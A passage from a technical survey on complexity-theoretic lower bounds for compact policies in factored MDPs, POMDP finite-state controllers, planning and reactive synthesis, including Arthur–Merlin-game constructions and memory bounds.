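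Liberatore (2002), in *The Size of MDP Factored Policies*, built an environment of this kind. It uses formulas made of clauses such as "x or y or not z". A formula is satisfiable if some setting of its n variables makes every clause true. 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable, is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP.

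The agent starts with an empty formula and repeats an action that adds a random variable, or the negation of one, to the state. Every three entries form a clause, and the agent continues until it has (2n)³ clauses, which is enough to express any formula of this type. It then declares the formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Declaring it unsatisfiable gives a reward of 1. If the agent declares it satisfiable, it draws a random setting of the variables and receives a reward of 2 × 2ⁿ if that setting makes the formula true, and 0 otherwise. If k settings make the formula true, the average reward for declaring it satisfiable is 2k, so that choice is better exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

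All formulas with n variables share one environment. If the environment for every n had a compact optimal policy, we could set the state to any formula and read the answer from the policy's action. NP would then be contained in P/poly, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level by the Karp-Lipton theorem.

Liberatore's proof uses the theory of compilability, which deals with problems whose input comes in two parts. The first part is available in advance, with unlimited time to turn it into a data structure of polynomial size. The second part arrives later and needs an answer in polynomial time. Here the MDP is the first part and the current state is the second. To show that preparation doesn't help, the proof must put all the difficulty into the second part. It can do this because two formulas with the same variables produce the same MDP and differ only in the state.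 The result therefore applies to any data structure that gives the next action quickly, including decision trees, rule lists and neural networks.

But it applies only to exactly optimal policies, and in this environment a trivial policy comes extremely close to the optimum. With ten variables, the agent writes 8,000 random clauses. Any given setting of the variables satisfies each clause with probability 7/8 and all of them with probability (7/8)⁸⁰⁰⁰, so a random formula is almost never satisfiable. An agent that always declares "unsatisfiable" earns 1, and the optimal policy earns less than 10⁻⁴⁶⁰ more. To rule out near-optimal policies too, Allender and colleagues needed an environment in which a policy that can't solve the hard problem earns almost nothing.

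### Arthur–Merlin games

They found it in Arthur–Merlin games, which are conversations about a yes-or-no question. Merlin has unlimited computing power and tries to convince Arthur that the answer is yes. Arthur has only polynomial time and a coin. In each round Arthur flips the coin a few times and shows Merlin the results as a challenge, and Merlin replies. After polynomially many rounds, Arthur accepts or rejects. The rules must satisfy two conditions for every question x of m bits:

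- If the true answer is yes, Merlin has a strategy that makes Arthur accept.
- If it is no, Arthur rejects with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, whatever Merlin does.

For a problem in NP, Merlin can send a solution, such as a colouring of a graph, and Arthur can check it without using the coin. Random challenges let Arthur check much more. Suppose Merlin claims that four settings of x and y make the formula "x or y" true, when only three do. For values of 0 and 1, the polynomial x + y − xy equals 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false, so the number of satisfying settings is the sum of this polynomial over all four settings.

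Arthur first asks for the sum over y alone, as a polynomial in x. The correct answer is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. Merlin needs a total of 4, so he has to send a different polynomial, such as 2x + 1. Arthur then picks a random number r from 0 to 100 and asks Merlin to justify the value 2r + 1 at x = r, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The correct value is r + 1, which equals 2r + 1 only if r = 0. So with probability 100/101, Merlin has to defend another false claim, with one fewer variable. Once no variables remain, Arthur can evaluate the original polynomial and see that Merlin's claim is false.

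This takes n rounds for n variables, even though the variables have 2ⁿ possible settings. An honest Merlin must compute sums with exponentially many terms, so he needs far more computing power than Arthur.

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan developed this kind of protocol, and Shamir extended it to every problem in PSPACE. No problem outside PSPACE has such a game, because polynomial memory is enough to compute Merlin's best replies. Arthur–Merlin games with polynomially many rounds can therefore decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. If Arthur may send only a constant number of challenges, the games define the class AM[2], which theorists generally believe is no larger than NP.

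### Turning the game into an environment

Merlin can see everything in Arthur's memory, including the coin flips, and chooses his next message accordingly. He is therefore following a policy in a fully observed environment, and Allender and colleagues construct that environment as follows:

| In the game | In the environment |
|---|---|
| Arthur's complete configuration, written in n bits | the state |
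| the question x | part of the starting state |
| the next bit of Merlin's message | the action, 0 or 1 |
| Arthur's coin flips | random transitions |
| one step of Arthur's program | one time step |
| Arthur accepts | the only reward |

There are three kinds of time step. When it is Merlin's turn, the action determines the bit that Arthur receives. When Arthur flips a coin, each result has probability one half under either action. When Arthur computes, either action advances his program by one step.

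Arthur's program runs on a Turing machine, a model of a computer with a reading head that moves along a tape of cells. At each step, the machine changes only the cell under the head, then moves the head by at most one cell. The next content of a cell therefore depends only on that cell and its neighbours, whether the head is there, and the machine's internal state. Each bit of the environment's next state depends on a constant number of bits of its present state, just as each machine in the ring depends on itself and one neighbour. A two-layer Bayes net can represent these dependencies with tables of constant size, so the description of the environment grows only in proportion to n.

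One bit of the state records whether Arthur has accepted, and the reward is a constant times that bit, so it is a linear function of the state. If the game lasts T steps, discounting multiplies the final reward by γᵀ, so Allender and colleagues set the constant to 1/γᵀ. The discounted reward for acceptance is then exactly 1, so a policy's expected return equals the probability that Arthur accepts. The highest expected return is 1 if the answer to x is yes and at most 2⁻ᵐ if it is no.

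The state has many more bits than the question. If Arthur's program takes m³ steps on an m-bit question, a 100-bit question gives an environment with about a million state variables.

### From a mediocre policy to a reliable circuit

Suppose these environments had compact policies that earn at least 1/100 of the best return from every starting state that encodes a question. Such a policy could lose 99 out of 100 games that a perfect Merlin would always win, but it would still give us a small circuit that answers the questions.

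The circuit takes a question x and plays 100 games, using the policy for Merlin's moves and random bits for Arthur's coin. It answers yes if Arthur accepts at least once. When the true answer is yes, the policy wins each game with probability at least 0.01, so all 100 games fail with probability at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. When the true answer is no, each game succeeds with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ, whatever the policy. For m = 50, the chance of any success in 100 games is then at most about 10⁻¹³. A policy that wins only 1% of games when the answer is yes is therefore enough to answer the question within these error bounds.

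The circuit still uses random bits, but a standard argument removes them. Repeating the procedure and taking a majority vote reduces the chance of error on each question to below 2⁻ᵐ. There are 2ᵐ questions, so the expected number of wrong answers is below 1, and some sequence of random bits gives no wrong answers. We can build that sequence into the circuit and keep its size polynomial, so the PSPACE problem that the game is based on would be in P/poly. This is a contradiction if we started with a problem outside P/poly.

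The argument works for any polynomial in place of 100, which gives the paper's first theorem. If P/poly does not contain PSPACE, there is a family of factored MDPs Mₙ such that, for any two polynomials s(n) and a(n), there are infinitely many n for which no circuit of size s(n) computes a policy whose expected return exceeds 1/a(n) times the optimum.

Polynomial-size circuits can simulate all the standard ways of writing a policy, including large neural networks. In these environments, then, no polynomial-size policy written in any of these ways earns a reasonable share of the optimum, so the theorem does not show that readable policies earn less than opaque ones. A short program could act optimally by searching, as in chess, but it would take exponential time.

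### Which starting states the theorem covers

The theorem compares a policy's return with the optimum separately for each starting state. The proof assumes a policy that does reasonably well from every starting state that encodes a question, so a compact policy might fail from only one of them. The proof gives no bound for a single starting state fixed in advance.

Allender and colleagues also remark that a result of Babai, Fortnow, Nisan and Wigderson lets one choose the PSPACE problem so that every compact policy does badly on a "non-negligible fraction" of the states. In complexity theory, this phrase usually means at least one over some polynomial, which can shrink as n grows. A policy that fails on one question in a thousand can still have a near-optimal average return, so the remark doesn't rule out compact policies that do well on average.

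A second theorem rules out much smaller returns. If AM[2] does not contain PSPACE, there is a family of factored MDPs such that, for any polynomial s(n), there are infinitely many n for which no circuit of size s(n) computes a policy with an expected return greater than 2⁻ᵐ⁺¹ times the optimum, where m is the length of the question. The paper writes n for both this length and the number of state bits, but the exponent has to be the length because it comes from the error probability of the game. For m = 50, the bound is about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ times the optimum.

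A policy this poor wins too rarely for anyone to detect by playing, so the proof uses Merlin again. If a compact policy with a slightly higher return existed, Merlin could send it to Arthur in his first message. When the answer is yes, the policy wins on more than twice as many of Arthur's coin sequences as any policy could when the answer is no. Merlin can use a protocol by Goldwasser and Sipser to convince Arthur that there are this many winning sequences. Roughly, Arthur picks a random function that assigns a short code to every coin sequence and asks for a winning sequence with a particular code. The more winning sequences there are, the more likely Merlin is to find one. This takes a constant number of rounds, so the PSPACE problem would be in AM[2].

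### Planning with a size limit

Since an optimal policy may be too large to store, a designer might look for the best policy of a given size. The longer version of Liberatore's paper examines how hard this is for environments with a polynomial number of time steps. Without a size limit, deciding whether some policy achieves a given return is PSPACE-hard. If the policy has to be a circuit of at most a given polynomial size, the problem is complete for NP^PP, a class most theorists believe is smaller than PSPACE.

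PP is a class of counting problems, such as deciding whether at least half of all settings of a formula's variables make it true. Deciding whether a given compact policy earns more than a certain return is such a problem, because the return is a sum over all possible histories. In NP^PP, a computer can first guess a compact policy and then check its return using a device that solves PP problems in one step. Limiting the policy's size makes the problem easier because it guarantees that the guess is short.

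This gives a second proof that compact optimal policies don't always exist. If they did, the size limit would make no difference, and PSPACE would be contained in NP^PP. Still, the limit doesn't make planning much easier, since NP^PP is at least as hard as the entire polynomial hierarchy.

Many planning programs compute a value function instead, which gives the expected return from each state. If the size of the value function is limited and each action has only a manageable number of possible results, planning becomes easier still, falling to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. But Liberatore shows that some compact policies have no compact value function, unless two complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are equal. A planner that stores only compact value functions may therefore miss good compact policies.

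Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar ordering. In one class of environments, circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can represent the dynamics and rewards, but computing the optimal policy is NP-complete. In another class, such circuits can represent both the environment and the optimal policy, but computing the value function, which gives the agent's expected future reward, is among the hardest problems in P.

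### How safe the assumption is

The theorem of Allender and colleagues rests on a weaker assumption than Liberatore's first proof. PSPACE contains NP, so if NP has no polynomial-size circuits, PSPACE has none either, but PSPACE could lack them even if NP had them.

Proving that a factored environment has no compact optimal policy currently requires an unproven assumption. Liberatore proves that if P = PSPACE, every factored MDP with a polynomial number of time steps has a compact optimal policy, provided the policy may use the history. A computer can find the best next action using polynomial memory, so if P = PSPACE, it can also do so in polynomial time, and a compact circuit can carry out the same calculation. An unconditional proof that some of these MDPs have no compact optimal policy of this kind would therefore prove that P ≠ PSPACE, which complexity theorists have tried and failed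 to do for decades.

Liberatore's argument also works if PSPACE problems merely have polynomial-size circuits. So if the assumption of Allender and colleagues is false, all these environments have compact optimal policies. No weaker assumption would be enough for their theorem.

Theorists have better reasons to believe that PSPACE-complete problems lack polynomial-size circuits than the failure to find any. If one of these problems had such circuits, every problem in PSPACE would. In an interactive proof, the prover, Merlin, could then send the verifier, Arthur, a circuit that computes Merlin's replies, and Arthur could finish the proof alone. One short message and some coin flips would be enough to verify who wins a game with hundreds of moves, even though winning requires a reply to every possible move by the opponent.

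Bill Gasarch makes a related point about P ≠ NP in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He is more convinced by the fact that one fast algorithm would solve every problem in NP than by the number of people who have looked for such an algorithm. He notes that three other popular assumptions, which all turned out to be false in October 2026, never had this kind of support.

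In the table, ε stands for any fixed positive number, and 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n.

| Assumption | What it rules out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM hypothesis | deciding in time n^(2−ε) whether three of n numbers sum to 0 | false: n^1.9992 is enough |
| APSP hypothesis | finding all shortest paths between n points in time n^(3−ε) | false: n^2.9995 is enough |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | solving 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n) | false: 2^O(n log log n / √log n) is enough |
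| Satisfiability Hypothesis | solving satisfiability for inputs of L bits in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) | open |
| NP is not in P/poly | polynomial-size circuits for 3-SAT | open |
| PSPACE is not in P/poly | polynomial-size circuits for all of PSPACE | open |

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) contains the first two refutations. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm and verified the main results in the proof checker Lean. Claude started from an algebraic identity that Schönhage published in 1981. The two researchers had tried similar approaches without success. Within weeks, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) found a different fast algorithm for 3SUM, described in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*.

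These results weaken the common argument that hardness assumptions are credible because experts have failed for decades to refute them. They also weaken the evidence from lower bounds for restricted types of algorithm. Researchers had proved that certain decision trees for 3SUM need a depth proportional to n², but this bound doesn't apply to the new algorithm, which isn't of that type.

But the refuted assumptions were much more delicate than the one about PSPACE. The 3SUM hypothesis concerned an exact exponent, so a tiny improvement was enough to refute it. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2 percent smaller than n². Refuting the assumption about PSPACE would require showing that polynomial-size circuits can solve problems whose best known solutions take exponential time.

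The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is more relevant because it concerns 3-SAT, the problem in Liberatore's environment. The new algorithms imply that the optimal policy there needs at most 2^o(n) gates, which grows more slowly than any fixed exponential in the number of variables n. The abstract of Liberatore's 2002 paper describes the policies as requiring exponential space, but the theorem shows only that they are larger than any polynomial, and that result still holds.

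The improvement also appears extremely slowly as n grows. For a million variables, log log n / √log n is about 0.97 with logarithms to base 2, so the exponent barely changes even if we ignore the hidden constant. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of this type, combined with the published reduction, gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) notes that the new algorithms do not save a fixed power in the exponent. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Satisfiability Hypothesis therefore remains plausible.

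So the events of October are a good reason to distrust claims about exact growth rates, but a much weaker reason to doubt that PSPACE lacks polynomial-size circuits. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, explains that many lower bounds based on 3SUM are now vacuous, although the reductions behind them are still correct. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used such reductions to turn one new algorithm into faster algorithms for many other problems. If PSPACE did have polynomial-size circuits, the theorem would likewise become vacuous, and the circuits would give compact policies for the environments that now seem to have none.

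### How natural the environments are

In these environments, each variable depends on a few others, there are only two actions, and the reward is linear. Engineers often assume this kind of structure to make planning manageable, but the theorem shows that it does not guarantee a compact good policy.

The content is much less natural. The variables are the tape cells of a computer that is checking a proof, and the agent receives no reward until the end, when it gets all or nothing. In the ring of machines, a policy that keeps thirty of the forty machines running gets three quarters of the maximum reward. The theorem also requires that the starting state can encode any instance of a PSPACE problem, and an administrator's network may never reach states that encode hard instances.

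The same difficulty arises in a simpler environment. Suppose the state displays the product of two large random primes, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for writing down either prime. To compute the reward, the environment only has to check a division. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers usually assume, every compact policy earns almost nothing, even on average over random starting states. The evidence for this assumption is weaker, because nobody has shown that a fast factoring method would solve every problem in NP, and a large quantum computer could factor quickly. But tasks of this kind occur in computer security, where designers make them hard on purpose.

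Many other tasks are hard only if the agent has to be exactly optimal. In the blocks world, finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but a short rule always finds a plan with at most twice the minimum number of moves. For some tasks we also have direct evidence that a fast policy exists. Experienced drivers choose their actions within a second or so, which leaves no time for an exponential search. A policy of limited size can therefore drive as well as they do, whatever the optimal policy looks like, though people may not be able to read it.

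## Environments that force a policy to remember

In the environments of Allender and colleagues, the agent sees the full state before every action. A driver sees much less, and has to remember a cyclist who has just passed behind a parked van. Hidden information can force a policy to keep a record of what it has seen, and some lower bounds on the size of this record do not depend on any unproved assumption.

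### Hidden states and finite-state controllers

In a partially observed MDP (POMDP), the agent receives an observation instead of the state, and the probability of each observation depends on the state. A policy may use the whole history of observations and actions, or the belief, which is the probability of each state given that history. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff, 2026) points out that both are hard to store, because the history keeps growing and a belief consists of real numbers. The optimal policy may even be infinitely large, according to *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 2013).

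A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed number of memory states. At each step it chooses an action based on its memory state and the current observation, then moves to a new memory state. A controller with B bits of memory has 2ᴮ states. A memoryless policy has only one state, so its action depends only on the current observation.

Suppose the owner of the machine from the earlier example can no longer see whether it works, and finds out what it has earned only at the end. It still fails with probability 0.1 in each hour of waiting, and γ is still 0.9. Starting with a working machine, the owner can expect these returns:

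| What the owner can use | Best rule | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| no memory | always wait | 5.26 |
| no memory, but random choices | reboot with probability 0.16 each hour | 6.41 |
| four memory states | reboot after three hours of waiting | 7.17 |
| five or more memory states | reboot after four hours of waiting | 7.32 |
| the machine's actual state | reboot when it fails | 9.17 |

More than five memory states would not help, because the owner has nothing else worth remembering.

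The loss from having no memory can be much greater. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, describes an environment with two states that look the same to the agent. In one state, action A earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while action B loses R and leaves the agent in place. In the other state, the effects of A and B are reversed. With R = 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that can see the state earns a return of 10. A deterministic memoryless policy always takes the same action, so at best it earns 1 once and then loses 1 at every step, for a return of −8. Choosing between the actions by coin toss gives an expected return of 0. An agent with one bit of memory can alternate between A and B, which earns at least 8 even if its first action is wrong. These returns are proportional to R,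 so the loss has no upper limit.

*Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy* (Loch and Singh, 1998) describes a maze that Michael Littman studied in 1994, in which the agent sees only the eight squares around it. Littman used a search method that is guaranteed to find the best of the roughly 10¹⁸ memoryless policies. That policy's routes from all 46 starting squares total 416 steps, 3 percent more than the 404 steps needed by an agent that always knows where it is.

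A smaller maze by Parr and Russell has eleven squares, and the agent sees only whether there are walls to its left and right. Three squares look the same, and one of them is next to a square with a penalty. The best memoryless policy therefore goes north in all three, and often keeps bumping into a wall until a random slip moves it on. It earns 0.024 per step. If the policy can also use the previous observation, the best return rises to 0.1124. Loch and Singh confirmed this by evaluating all 1,048,576 such policies. Remembering two previous observations gave no further improvement.

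Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) shows that this remains true for policies that can randomize their actions but observe nothing. Memory doesn't make the search easier, because, as *My Brain is Full* (2013) notes, a controller with k memory states is a memoryless policy for a larger environment whose state includes the memory.

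### The cost of each missing bit

Kutay and colleagues prove a lower bound on the return that any controller with B bits of memory must lose. The bound is largest when the agent often reaches situations that look alike but call for different actions. In one example, the bound is exact. An object moves at random around a ring of K places, and the agent earns 1 at each step for naming the object's place. The sensor reports the place with probability q and otherwise reports only how far the object just moved. An agent with enough memory can always name the right place by adding up the movements.

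With only B bits, the agent can name at most 2ᴮ different places after a given movement report, one for each memory state. The object is equally likely to be in any of the K places, so the agent is right with probability at most 2ᴮ/K. If 2ᴮ divides K, it can achieve this by remembering only the remainder when the position is divided by 2ᴮ, and guessing the rest. The share of the best return that it loses is

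γ(1 − q)(1 − 2ᴮ/K).

Six bits of memory are enough for 64 places. If q is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, an agent with five bits loses about 40 percent of the return, and one with four bits loses 61 percent. So unlike many bounds for optimal policies, this bound also shows that an agent with too little memory can't have even a merely good policy.

The requirement is similar when the agent doesn't know which of two environments it is in. The theorem of Yamin and colleagues quantifies how clearly its memory must separate them. Suppose every good policy reaches a certain state by step 10, the two environments require different actions there, and the wrong action lowers the reward by 1. With γ = 0.9, that mistake reduces the return by about 0.35. If the agent's loss is at most 0.035 in each environment, the probability distributions of its memory in the two cases can overlap by at most 20 percent.

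Many standard test problems need very little memory. Kutay and colleagues designed controllers with two to four bits of memory for eleven of them, and on eight the controller's return was within 1 percent of the return of a planner that tracks the full belief. The clearest exception was a maze called 4x5x2, where their four-bit controller earned 0.60 and the planner earned 2.08. These results come from a search and are not lower bounds, so a better four-bit controller may exist.

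### Remembering a set

The amount of memory a policy needs can also grow exponentially with the length of its observations. Suppose a policy observes any number of n-bit strings, one at a time, and must then report whether a particular string was among them. There are 2ⁿ strings, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) sets it may have observed. A policy that always answers correctly must end up in a different memory state for each set. If two sets led to the same state, the policy would give the same answer for both about a string that belongs to only one of them. So it needs 2^(2ⁿ) memory states, or 2ⁿ bits. That is 1,024 bits for n = 10, and about 137 gigabytes for n = 40.

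The environment can be much smaller than the controller. It can choose the question at the start, keep it hidden, and record only whether that one string has appeared. For n = 10, its state is the hidden string, the displayed string and a few more bits, fewer than 30 bits in all. The controller needs far more memory because it has to prepare for every possible question.

Although the controller needs a large memory, its program can be very short. It keeps one bit for each string, sets the bit to 1 when the string appears, and looks it up when asked about that string. Anyone who can inspect the memory can see which strings the controller has recorded, and so can tell what it will answer.

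Allowing mistakes saves some memory. If each string has a 50 percent chance of being on the list, the entropy bound from the answer-key example shows that 90 percent accuracy with n = 10 still takes about 544 bits. Short lists save much more, since a controller can record ten 40-bit strings in 400 bits. The 137 gigabytes are necessary only if the list can be extremely long.

### A bound without unproved assumptions

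The set-recall task only needs a short program. We can use a result from *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) to show that program and memory together must sometimes be large. The paper's environments consist of true-or-false variables, only some of which the agent can observe. A plan is a finite graph in which some nodes specify an action and others branch on the observable variables. It may contain loops, such as "roll the die until it shows six". A plan succeeds if it reaches the goal with probability 1, however long that takes.

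Rintanen proved that deciding whether a successful plan exists is 2-EXPTIME-complete. The class 2-EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2ⁿ) steps, and EXPTIME is the corresponding class for exponential time. The time hierarchy theorem, which needs no unproved assumption, shows that 2-EXPTIME contains problems outside EXPTIME.

Suppose every solvable environment had a successful controller whose program and memory were both of polynomial size. A computer could then decide whether an environment is solvable by guessing a controller and checking it. The environment's state, the controller's memory and the controller's position in its program together take up polynomially many bits, so there are at most exponentially many combinations. The controller succeeds if the goal can still be reached from every combination that can occur, and a computer can check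 this in polynomial space by following one path at a time.

A controller that passes the check is also a plan in Rintanen's sense, with one node for each combination of memory and program position, so the computer never accepts an unsolvable environment. By Savitch's theorem, any problem a computer can solve in polynomial space with guesses is also in PSPACE. The planning problem would therefore be in PSPACE, and hence in EXPTIME, which contradicts the time hierarchy theorem. So some solvable environments have no such controller.

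This holds even if the controller can compute for an exponentially long time before each action. Doubly exponential time is so much longer than exponential time that the same argument also rules out somewhat larger controllers. Specifically, there is a constant c > 0 such that, for infinitely many sizes m, some solvable environment with a description of size m requires a controller whose program and memory together exceed 2^(mᶜ) bits.

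Rintanen's classification shows why hidden variables matter. The table gives the class for which each version of the problem is complete when there may be several possible starting states. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory.

| What the agent observes | Actions with certain results | Actions with random results |
|---|---|---|
| everything | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
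| some variables | EXPSPACE | 2-EXPTIME |

If the agent observes everything, the argument only shows that small controllers for all solvable environments would imply PSPACE = EXPTIME, which nobody has disproved. In the other two rows, assuming that such controllers exist leads to a contradiction, because PSPACE is provably smaller than both EXPSPACE and 2-EXPTIME.

### A task that requires counting

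Rintanen's proof uses a counting task to show what the controller has to remember. In a version with a simpler goal, the agent operates an imaginary binary counter with N = 2ⁿ digits, all 0 at the start. Each time the counter goes up by one, a single digit changes from 0 to 1 and all the digits to its right change from 1 to 0. The agent must announce which digit changes to 1. With three digits, the counter goes through 000, 001, 010, 011 and 100, so the agent announces the rightmost digit, the middle, the rightmost again and then the leftmost. It wins when it announces the leftmost digit without a detectable error along the way.

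The environment picks one digit of the counter at random, hides the choice from the agent and stores only that digit's value. The agent fails if it announces that the watched digit changes to 1 when it is already 1, or if it announces a digit further left while the watched digit is still 0. An agent that jumps straight to the leftmost digit wins only if that is the watched digit.

To be certain of winning, the agent must count correctly, which takes 2ᴺ⁻¹ announcements, and it receives no useful observations while counting. A deterministic controller that returned to an earlier memory state would therefore repeat the same announcements forever and never reach the leftmost digit. So the controller needs at least 2ᴺ⁻¹ memory states, or N − 1 bits, although about 2n variables are enough to describe the environment's state.

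If the controller may sometimes fail, the bound falls only roughly in proportion to its success rate. Suppose it wins for a fraction s of the possible watched digits. If we read only those digits as a binary number, each announcement raises the number by at most 1, and all of those digits except the leftmost must be 1 before the controller can win. This takes at least 2^(sN − 1) announcements, so the controller needs at least sN − 1 bits. For n = 10, certain success takes 1,023 bits and winning half the time takes at least 511.

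The time this requires is a much more serious problem than the memory. A text message can hold 1,023 bits, but no agent could make 2¹⁰²³ announcements before the end of the universe. Unless the discount factor is 1 or extraordinarily close to it, discounting would also reduce the reward to almost nothing.

A controller never needs more memory than a record of its whole history would take. If a task lasts for a polynomial number of steps and each observation is short, polynomial memory is enough, and any remaining difficulty is in computing the right action from the record. Discounting also limits the memory needed for near-optimal behaviour. With γ = 0.99, a record of the first 1,000 steps is enough, because everything after them accounts for about 0.004 percent of the largest possible return. The unconditional bounds are therefore relevant mainly to systems that run for a very long time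 and must never fail.

### Controllers built from specifications

Engineers want some systems to behave correctly forever, such as the circuit that decides which of several devices may use a shared connection. In reactive synthesis, they write a specification, and a computer tries to construct a system that satisfies it for every sequence of inputs. They often write the specification in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "next", "always" and "eventually". A typical requirement is that every request is eventually followed by a grant.

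In 1989, Pnueli and Rosner showed that synthesis from LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. In *Synthesis of Designs* (2006), Pnueli attributes one exponential to translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton and the other to making that automaton deterministic. The resulting systems can also be doubly exponential in size. For every n, *Bounded Cycle Synthesis* (2016) gives a specification of length proportional to n for which every correct system contains a cycle of length doubly exponential in n. *The Complexity of Transducer Synthesis from Multi-Sequential Specifications* (2019) proves a doubly exponential lower bound for a different kind of specification.

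The set-recall task also shows this. An LTL formula of polynomial length can require the system to answer "yes" exactly when some earlier string matches the question bit by bit. Every correct system then needs 2^(2ⁿ) states, for the reason given above.

But the number of states can be a misleading measure of size. An n-bit counter has 2ⁿ states, while its program is only a few lines long. Fearnley, Peled and Schewe (2012), in *Synthesis of Succinct Systems*, therefore measure the size of the program and its memory. Their main result is for computation tree logic (CTL), which can also require that a certain future remain possible, whether or not it happens. They prove that every satisfiable CTL specification has a correct system with a polynomial-size program and polynomial memory if and only if PSPACE = EXPTIME.

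If small systems always existed, a polynomial-space algorithm could guess one and check it, much as in the argument about Rintanen's plans. Since CTL synthesis is EXPTIME-complete, this would put all of EXPTIME in PSPACE. For the converse, Fearnley and colleagues describe a program that stores very little. After each input, it tries possible outputs until it finds one after which the specification can still be satisfied. This check takes exponential time, but if PSPACE = EXPTIME, it needs only polynomial memory. Small systems that also respond in polynomial time always exist if and only if P/poly contains EXPTIME.

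Most theorists believe that both conditions are false, so some CTL specifications probably have no small system. Fearnley and colleagues suggest, more optimistically, that the specifications engineers actually write may well have small systems, because proving that some family of CTL specifications needs large ones would settle a famous open problem. This is weak evidence, because specifications that need large systems could be common even if it is hard to prove that they need them.

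The set-recall formula shows, without any complexity-theoretic assumption, that LTL specifications sometimes require exponential memory. Even exponential size may not always be enough. Fearnley and colleagues prove that EXPSPACE would equal 2-EXPTIME if every satisfiable LTL specification had a system whose program and memory were at most exponential in size.

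## Short programs that search instead of storing answers

The small CTL controller that Fearnley and colleagues describe may compute for an exponentially long time before each output. In any finite, fully observed environment, a policy can also either store the right actions or compute them when it needs them. If the environment has a short description, a program that computes them can be short, so a lower bound on the size of good policies has to assume a limit on their running time.

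### A short optimal policy always exists

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string or a policy is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, which is the measure Legg used for predictors. We have already seen that a policy can store the environment's description and work out each action with a general solver. In terms of K, every finite MDP with a computable description therefore has an optimal policy for which

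K(policy) ≤ K(environment) + c.

The constant c is essentially the length of the solver, which is the same for all environments. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most the length of a translator between the two languages.

*Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2012) makes the same observation about plans, which are sequences of actions that lead to a goal. A planning problem, together with a program that lists all its solutions, is already a compact representation of those solutions. Bäckström and Jonsson call this representation trivial and not very useful, because it doesn't provide quick access to the actions.

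A chess endgame table can be far larger than its shortest description. It gives the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. To build one, a program starts from all the checkmates and works backwards, marking the positions from which a player can force one. According to *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), tables for seven pieces took more than a hundred terabytes. But the rules of chess and this method fit into a few pages of code, so the K of the tables is tiny. Nearly all of those terabytes store the results of calculation so that the user doesn't have to repeat it.

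### Fast plans and small plans

Ginsberg's counting argument covered universal plans in which the right actions for different states are unrelated. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström studied planning problems with short descriptions, built from true-or-false variables and deterministic actions. A universal plan for such a problem only has to reach the goal, by any route, from every state where that is possible. They proved that some of these problems have no universal plan that has polynomial size and runs in polynomial time and memory, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

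The proof turns 3-SAT into a planning problem. The agent can declare each of n variables true or false, but not both, and it can tick a clause once one of its literals is true. The goal is to have all (2n)³ possible clauses ticked. Clauses that aren't in the formula start out ticked, so the planning problems for formulas with n variables differ only in their starting state, as in Liberatore's environment. The agent can't undo anything, so a wrong truth value can make the goal unreachable.

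Each action makes one more statement true, so the agent stops after at most 8n³ + 2n actions. If a small, fast universal plan existed, we could follow it from the starting state for any formula and see whether it reaches the goal, which would put NP in P/poly. Unlike the trivial policy in Liberatore's environment, a policy that chooses wrongly here fails completely. The theorem does not rule out small, fast plans that succeed from most starting states.

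If the plan may be large, it can be a decision tree that stores the first action of a shortest solution for every state. With 100 variables, the tree finds an action in 100 tests but has about 10³⁰ leaves. If the plan may be slow, a constant-size planner is enough. It takes the problem and the current state, searches for a shortest solution using polynomial memory, and returns the first action.

The planner has to look for a shortest solution, because an agent that replans at every step might otherwise never finish. Suppose the goal is to open a door, and the agent can also switch a lamp. A planner that accepts any valid plan might return "switch the lamp off, then open the door" when the lamp is on, and "switch the lamp on, then open the door" when it is off. Both plans are valid, but an agent that carries out only the first action of each new plan will switch the lamp on and off forever.

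Jonsson and colleagues also consider an agent that picks its moves at random in domains where it can undo every action, such as suitable versions of the blocks world and the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The agent will eventually reach the goal if it is reachable. The expected number of moves is at most proportional to the number of states times the number of links between them. With a counter, the agent can give up once it has made enough moves that it would probably have found a reachable goal.

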